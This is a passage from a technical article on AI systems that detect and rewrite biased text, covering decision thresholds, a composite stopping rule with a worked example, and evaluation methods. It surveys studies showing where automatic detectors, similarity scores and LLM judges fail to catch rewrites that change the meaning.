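The threshold is 0.25 if a missed bias is three times as bad as a needless edit, and 0.75 if a needless edit is three times as bad as a missed bias. A rewriter that removes the bias only 60% of the time provides 60% of the benefit, which raises the first threshold to about 0.36.

A detector's scores are often poor estimates of probability, especially when it learned from data with far more bias than the text it now checks. Suppose half of its training sentences were biased, but only 10% of the new ones are. A score of 0.7 corresponds to odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.33. Multiplying by the new odds of bias, 0.1 to 0.9, gives 0.26, or a probability of 21%. If the threshold is 0.25, the program should leave that sentence alone.

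The same reasoning can help choose between detectors. On BABE's test set, bias-detector missed 54 fewer biased sentences than DA-RoBERTa but flagged 25 more neutral ones. It is the better choice unless a needless edit is more than about twice as bad as a missed bias. In 1,000 sentences of which only 100 are biased, the same error rates would give about 10 fewer misses and 51 more needless flags. In that case, bias-detector is better only if a missed bias is more than about five times as bad as a needless edit.

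When nobody can quantify the harm from each kind of error, developers can plot missed biases against needless flags and look for a bend in the curve. Miao and colleagues found a setting for MARS-Gov at which needless flags fell with little loss of recall, and it worked for all the models they tried. This method helps developers avoid obviously bad settings, but they still have to decide how many needless edits they would accept to avoid one missed bias.

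The program can also refer a text to a person when it is unsure whether the text is biased. Suppose a needless edit has a loss of 1, a missed bias 3 and a person's review 0.5. If $p$ is the probability that the text is biased, leaving the text alone has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is below about 0.17, and rewriting it has the lowest when $p$ is above 0.5. Between those values, the program should ask a person.

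### A composite rule

The rule below combines the safeguards that the evidence supports. It compares every version with the original, keeps the best one, requires a minimum improvement, stops when edits stay small, and always limits the number of rounds. Nobody has tested this exact combination, and the numbers would need adjusting for a real detector. The threshold of 0.25 assumes that missing a bias is three times as bad as making a needless edit.

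```
score = detector(original)
if the detector failed: return original, "not checked"
if score <= 0.25:       return original, "passed unchanged"

best, best_score = original, score
quiet_rounds = 0

for round in 1 to 4:
    new = rewriter(best, reasons for the last rejection)
    if new is empty: stop the loop

    score = detector(new)
    kept  = share of the original's factual claims still in new
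    edit  = edit_distance(best, new)
    if a check failed: return original, "not checked"

    if kept == 1 and score <= 0.25:
        return new, "passed"
    if kept == 1 and score <= best_score - 0.05:
        best, best_score = new, score

    if edit < 0.02: quiet_rounds = quiet_rounds + 1
    else:           quiet_rounds = 0
    if quiet_rounds == 2: stop the loop

if best is not original: return best, "improved but not passed"
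return original, "refer to a person"
```

The following trace uses an invented sentence and invented bias scores. The sentence makes five factual claims: the subsidy is the mayor's, it is for developers, it passed, the margin was one vote, and the vote was on Tuesday. Edit size is the share of words that differ from the best version so far.

| Round | Text | Bias | Claims kept | Edit size | Result |
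| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The mayor's reckless subsidy for greedy developers scraped through by one vote on Tuesday. | 0.93 | 5 of 5 | | The loop starts |
| 1 | The mayor's controversial subsidy for developers scraped through by one vote on Tuesday. | 0.64 | 5 of 5 | 0.14 | New best version |
| 2 | A subsidy for developers passed on Tuesday. | 0.08 | 3 of 5 | 0.62 | Rejected for losing the mayor and the margin |
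| 3 | The mayor's controversial subsidy for developers passed by one vote on Tuesday. | 0.41 | 5 of 5 | 0.15 | New best version |
| 4 | The mayor's subsidy for developers passed by one vote on Tuesday. | 0.17 | 5 of 5 | 0.08 | Passed |

After the rejection in round 2, the rewriter goes back to the version from round 1, which still contains the facts lost in round 2.

Simpler rules would have ended this run differently. A bias threshold alone would have accepted the sentence from round 2, which has the lowest score but leaves out the mayor and the margin. A rule that accepts any improvement would have ended the loop in round 1, with "controversial" and "scraped through" still in place. A rule that stops when the bias score does not improve from one round to the next would have stopped in round 3, when the score rose from 0.08 to 0.41. If the rewriter had left the round 3 sentence unchanged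 in round 4, the composite rule would have reached its cap and returned that sentence labeled "improved but not passed".

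## How can one test whether rewriting removed the bias?

A stopping rule decides whether one text is clean, using scores the program can compute while it runs. A test of the whole system measures how often those decisions are right across many texts, and it can use evidence unavailable to the program, such as readers' opinions. For example, the subsidy sentence in the previous section passed with a bias score of 0.17. Testing the system would include checking whether readers find most sentences with that score neutral, which requires many sentences.

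The test has to measure how much bias the system removed, whether the rewrite kept the original meaning, whether it reads well, and whether the system left neutral text unchanged. It needs all four measures because any one of these is easy to achieve alone. For example, a rewriter that replaced every article with the same neutral, well-written paragraph would score well on neutrality and fluency but lose the articles' meaning.

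*Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) also checks emotional tone when rewriting toxic language. A classifier labels each rewrite as toxic, neutral or polite, which helps detect when a rewriter turns an angry complaint into a courteous one. Opinion pieces need a similar check, because a rewriter can remove the opinion along with the loaded words.

### MARS-Gov's four measures

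Miao and colleagues defined four measures for MARS-Gov, their system for Dutch government documents, which rewrites a flagged sentence once and then re-checks it. The *bias mitigation rate* (BMR) is the share of correctly flagged sentences whose rewrite passes the re-check:

$$\text{BMR} = \frac{\text{biased sentences flagged, rewritten and then cleared}}{\text{biased sentences flagged}}$$

*Semantic fidelity* (SF) is the average similarity between original and rewrite, taken over the set $S$ of successful rewrites only:

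$$\text{SF} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \cos(\phi(x_i), \phi(x_i'))$$

Here $x_i$ is an original sentence, $x_i'$ is its rewrite, and $\phi$ is a fixed model that turns a sentence into an embedding.

The *bias governance score* (BGS) multiplies these two by the detector's recall:

$$\text{BGS} = \text{Recall} \times \text{BMR} \times \text{SF}$$

The *over-governance rate* (OGR) is the detector's false positive rate under another name:

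$$\text{OGR} = \frac{\text{neutral sentences flagged}}{\text{neutral sentences}}$$

Suppose a system receives 1,000 biased sentences. With a recall of 0.90 it flags 900, and with a mitigation rate of 0.80 it clears 720 of those after rewriting. If the average similarity is 0.95, the governance score is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684.

A system with a recall of 0.72 and a mitigation rate of 1.00 would get the same score but would be worse to rely on. It would miss 280 biased sentences without warning, whereas the first system misses only 100 and can send the 180 that failed the re-check to a person. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that different trade-offs can produce similar scores, so they report the components separately. The score excludes the over-governance rate, and none of the four measures covers fluency.

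| System | Recall | BMR | SF | BGS | OGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.827 | 0.661 | 15.2% |
| MARS-Gov, GPT-4o | 0.863 | 0.934 | 0.939 | 0.757 | 3.5% |
| MARS-Gov, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.884 | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.806 | 2.6% |
| MARS-Gov, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.895 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.808 | 2.5% |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system has slightly lower recall than the plain prompt, so its higher governance score comes entirely from mitigation and fidelity. A single prompt that combined the legal evidence with all the tasks scored 0.735, about halfway between the plain prompt and the full system.

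Miao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the legal evidence, the detector's F1 fell from 0.880 to 0.824. Without the scout and its temporary jurors, F1 fell by 0.035. Without the re-check, the governance score fell from 0.808 to 0.646, but the mitigation rate rose to 98%, presumably because every rewrite then counted as a success.

That last fall is hard to explain. BMR times SF equals the total similarity of the successful rewrites divided by the number of biased sentences flagged. Skipping the re-check can only add rewrites to that total, so the score should have stayed level or risen slightly. Something else must have changed in that version of the system, so the result is weak evidence that re-checking improves the rewrites.

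The experts who labelled the dataset judged only the original sentences. The paper reports no human ratings of the rewrites.

### When a system's own detector checks its rewrites

The mitigation rate of 0.951 means that MARS-Gov's detector cleared the rewrites of 95.1% of the sentences it had correctly flagged. This measure is weak because the same detector that triggered the rewriting also judged the result, and AutoJourn's reported reduction in bias has the same problem. Miao and colleagues applied one frozen version of the detector to every system's rewrites, so the standard was the same for all of them. But only MARS-Gov's rewriter had worked from the reports of the jurors that would judge its output.

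An experiment with human judges shows how large the difference can be. *Neutralizing the Narrative* (Kuo, Chu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to find biased paragraphs in US crime news, rewrite them under three prompts and judge the results. Five people also judged each rewrite.

| Original paragraph | Clean afterwards, according to people | Clean afterwards, according to GPT-4o mini |
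| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderately biased | 55–56% | 84–90% |
| Extremely biased | 32–45% | 72–86% |

On the original articles, GPT-4o mini matched the majority of the annotators 92.5% of the time. That may overstate its skill, because the annotators were also evaluating the model's scores and may have been influenced by them. Even so, it agreed with people much less often on its own rewrites. With the most thorough prompt, it cleared 86.4% of its rewrites of extremely biased paragraphs, while people cleared 44.8%. If both figures refer to the same paragraphs, GPT-4o mini cleared at least three quarters of those that people still found biased.

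How much would this matter for MARS-Gov? Let $p$ be the share of rewrites that are really clean and $m$ the share of still-biased rewrites that the detector clears. The detector clears 97.5% of neutral sentences, so if that holds for clean rewrites too,

$$0.975\,p + m(1 - p) = 0.951$$

| Still-biased rewrites that the detector clears ($m$) | Rewrites that are really clean ($p$) |
| --- | --- |
| 10.5%, its miss rate on original sentences | 97% |
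| 75%, as with GPT-4o mini | 89% |
| 90% | 68% |

(The first result is higher than 95.1% because the detector would also wrongly flag some clean rewrites.)

The reported rate could therefore reflect very good results or mediocre ones. Having people label a few hundred of the rewrites would help show which.

### What automatic scores for meaning miss

Word-overlap scores compare the words in two texts. The simplest divides the number of distinct words that the texts share by the number of distinct words in either. This invented example applies it to two rewrites of a loaded sentence:

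| Version | Overlap with the original |
| --- | --- |
| The report does not blame the mayor for the disgraceful delay. | 1.00 |
| The report does blame the mayor for the delay. | 0.78 |
| The report does not hold the mayor responsible for the delay. | 0.64 |

The second sentence scores higher than the third, even though it reverses the report's finding and the third preserves it. A bias detector would probably pass both, because neither contains "disgraceful".

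Researchers sometimes use overlap to measure fluency as well. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* scores fluency by comparing each output with a human rewrite, using overlap and embedding measures. A fluent sentence can score badly on such a test because its wording differs from the human rewrite.

Embedding similarity is also often high for sentences with opposite meanings, even though it is meant to solve this problem by comparing meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences about a grant programme, one saying that more funding "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

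Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a guard meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It flagged a rewrite when its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it caught none. The lowest score was 0.83, and changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, in the same range as the broken ones. The guard did worst when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed.

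This happens because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful restatement may change nearly every word. In Frias's test sentences, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements only about 0.06. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two best embedding models scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. Some embeddings therefore capture the difference, but putting one of those models into the guard did not fix the guard. The sentence collections were small and had a single annotator, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

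MARS-Gov's average fidelity of 0.949 looks less reassuring given the drug example. The two scores come from different embedding models and languages, so they are not directly comparable, but an average that high could still include some rewrites that reverse the original meaning. People can also rank rewriters differently than embedding similarity does. In the crime news experiment, Kuo and colleagues found that embedding similarity was highest for the prompt that changed the least text, while people thought a more thorough prompt had kept the content best.

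LLM judges can recognise a reversed claim, but they are more likely to approve a changed claim when the rest of the text has changed too. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed the strength of one claim in each of 80 short passages, for example from "often" to "always" or from "roughly" to "exactly". Four models judged whether the new passage preserved the meaning in three tests. In the first, everything else stayed the same. In the second, a model had reworded all the other sentences. The third used the reworded passages again but gave the judges a checklist that covered qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and cause. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved the change.

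| Judge | One change only | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only change. In the reworded passage, it approved the same change and described it as minor in its explanation. So the judge detected the difference but didn't treat it as a reason to reject the rewrite, which is probably why a short checklist helped so much.

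Using the checklist, GLM wrongly rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed. Kaliutau didn't test faithful rewordings of whole passages, so nobody knows how many of those a model using the checklist would reject.

Better models may not remove the need for such precautions. Lai and colleagues used the preferences they discovered to build a harder test for LLM judges, and four of the five strong models they tested did no better than guessing.

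### Designing a fairer test

The test set should include neutral texts as well as biased ones, including difficult neutral texts with ugly quotations or factual reports of violence. UnBias-Plus's developers found its needless edits because they included neutral sentences in their tests. *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model to replace gendered words in English, such as "he", with "they" and similar forms, and tested it on 500 sentences with gendered words and 500 without. Rewriting cut the rate of wrong words in the gendered sentences from 10.72% to 0.43%. In the others the rate stayed at 0.00%, so the model left them unchanged. About 30% of its training examples needed no rewriting, which may have helped. Replacing pronouns is much easier than removing slant, so a bias loop is unlikely to get a perfect score.

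Each text should go through the full loop and also through a single rewrite with the same model, because the first rewrite alone could account for a good result. A third version, which the model rewrites only for style, would show how much of the improvement comes from rewriting of any kind. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that studies often compare a model trained on debiased text with the original model, and so credit the debiasing with changes that any further training might have caused. In their own experiments, training on debiased data did not consistently improve results on bias benchmarks.

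Testers need many texts to detect a small difference between two systems. To tell a system that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, they need about 200 texts per system (for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). To tell 93% from 90%, they need about 1,350 per system. Running the same texts through both systems usually reduces the number of texts needed.

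A held-out detector, meaning one the loop did not use, should differ from the loop's detector in its training data and preferably in its design. Two classifiers trained on the same news sentences will tend to miss the same biases. If the loop uses a prompted language model, the testers could use both a classifier trained on labels from a different panel of annotators and a model from a different company.

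A held-out detector also makes mistakes. In *DART* (2026), a paper on training models to answer accurately when differences between groups matter, a second model rewrote answers that a hate-speech classifier was especially likely to flag. The classifier then flagged 46.2% of them, down from 68.4%. *DART* attributes the remaining flags largely to answers that had to name a group or repeat a harmful claim to address it. If a bias loop reduced such a detector's flag rate to zero, it would be worth checking whether the text still mentioned the groups. The detector's flag rate on the neutral controls is a more realistic target than zero.

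People with different politics, and people from the groups the texts describe, should judge the versions without knowing which is the original or which system wrote each rewrite. *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), a preregistered study with US readers, shows why readers' judgments matter.

Feroz and Kunst took ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from the liberal outlet MSNBC and had o3-mini, a model from early 2025, rewrite them in two ways. In the first experiment, the model could only swap emotive words for milder ones. In the second, it could rephrase whole sentences in a style meant for conservatives. Each reader saw only one version of a headline. Each experiment had 176 conservative readers, and the second also had 172 liberals. Feroz and Kunst also had o3-mini answer the same questions as the readers while playing the role of each one.

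| Effect of the rewrite | Word swaps | Reframing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias that conservatives perceived (scale 0–6) | −0.09, not significant | −0.34 |
| The same, as simulated by o3-mini | −0.44 | −0.96 |
| Conservatives' trust in the headline (scale 1–7) | +0.05, not significant | +0.37 |
| Judgements that a factual claim had changed | 24% | 38% |

Five other models, including GPT-5, also predicted that the word swaps would work. A team that tested its rewriter on simulated readers would have been confident that the swaps worked, even though real readers hardly noticed them.

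Reframing did work, and liberal readers did not find the new headlines more biased against their own side. But it was more likely to change the facts, according to conservative raters who compared the versions. One original called Trump's executive order an "attack on the Civil Rights Act" and "a license to discriminate". In the reframed version, the order is "viewed as permitting discrimination", which turns the writer's accusation into a report of what unnamed people think. Even the word swap changed the meaning here, because it replaced "attack" with "criticism", and an executive order can weaken a law without criticising it.

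Results also depend on whether readers see the versions side by side or one at a time. When a separate group of 100 conservatives saw the original and word-swapped headlines side by side, they rated the new ones as statistically significantly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1. Readers who saw one version at a time showed no significant effect. A good test would use both methods, because side-by-side comparison is better for finding small improvements, while showing one version at a time is closer to how people read the news.

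**Facts.** The testers can use the list of claims described earlier to find facts that the rewrite lost. They should also check each claim in the rewrite against the original to find invented ones, such as mentions of critics whom nobody has identified. The list should record how certain, frequent or precise each claim is. Otherwise "the drug may cause nausea" and "the drug causes nausea" could count as the same claim, and Kaliutau's results suggest that an LLM judge would often miss the difference.

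The program should save every version of each text, including texts that never pass, so that testers can apply all these checks to each round of rewriting. If the loop's own score keeps improving after round 1 while readers' ratings and held-out detectors' scores stay the same, the extra rounds are probably only producing wording that the loop's detector misses. The results for each round should cover all the texts that entered the loop. Otherwise, the results for round 4 would cover only the difficult texts that were still failing.

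Published studies have used parts of this design:

| Study | Who or what judged the bias | Check on meaning | Neutral texts among those tested | Results by round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miao and colleagues | The system's own detector | Embedding similarity | Yes | No, one rewrite |
| Kuo and colleagues | Five people per paragraph, and the rewriting model | Human ratings and embedding similarity | Not in the rewriting test | No, three separate prompts |
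| Feroz and Kunst | Conservative and liberal readers | Raters reported changed claims | No | No, two separate prompts |
| Amrhein and colleagues | People whom gender-fair language might affect | Comparison with a correct version | Yes | No, one rewrite |

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a loop has passed 10,000 articles. The testers draw 100 of them at random, independent readers check each one, and they find no bias. If a share $p$ of all the passed articles were biased, and the readers always recognised bias, the chance of this result would be

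$$(1 - p)^{100}$$

If readers check a random sample of 100 articles from a rewritten set of 10,000 and find no bias, some of the other articles may still be biased. When a fraction $p$ of the set is biased, the chance of finding no biased articles in the sample is about $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.03, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$. The readers can therefore rule out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but a rate of 3% would still mean 300 biased articles among the 10,000. For a clean sample of $n$ texts, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 texts and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the readers find one biased article among the 100, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

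Readers also miss some biased articles, so the limit has to be divided by the share they recognise. For a clean sample of 100, the limit rises from about 3% to about 3.7% if they recognise 80% of biased articles, and to about 6% if they recognise half. If they cannot recognise a kind of bias at all, even a clean sample of 3,000 sets no limit on it. For example, readers who see only the finished article may have no way of knowing that it leaves out the most important objection to a policy.

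The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent. A hundred sentences from five articles may share the same few problems, so they provide less evidence than a hundred sentences from different articles. The limit also applies only to the mix of texts the testers sampled from, so a clean result for local council news is little evidence that election coverage is clean.

Finally, the developers cannot keep drawing samples until one is clean. A system that leaves 3% of articles biased has about a 5% chance of producing a clean sample of 100, but the chance that at least one of 20 samples is clean is about 62%. If they adjust the loop after a bad sample, they need a new sample to test the adjusted version, and they should report the earlier failures along with the new result.
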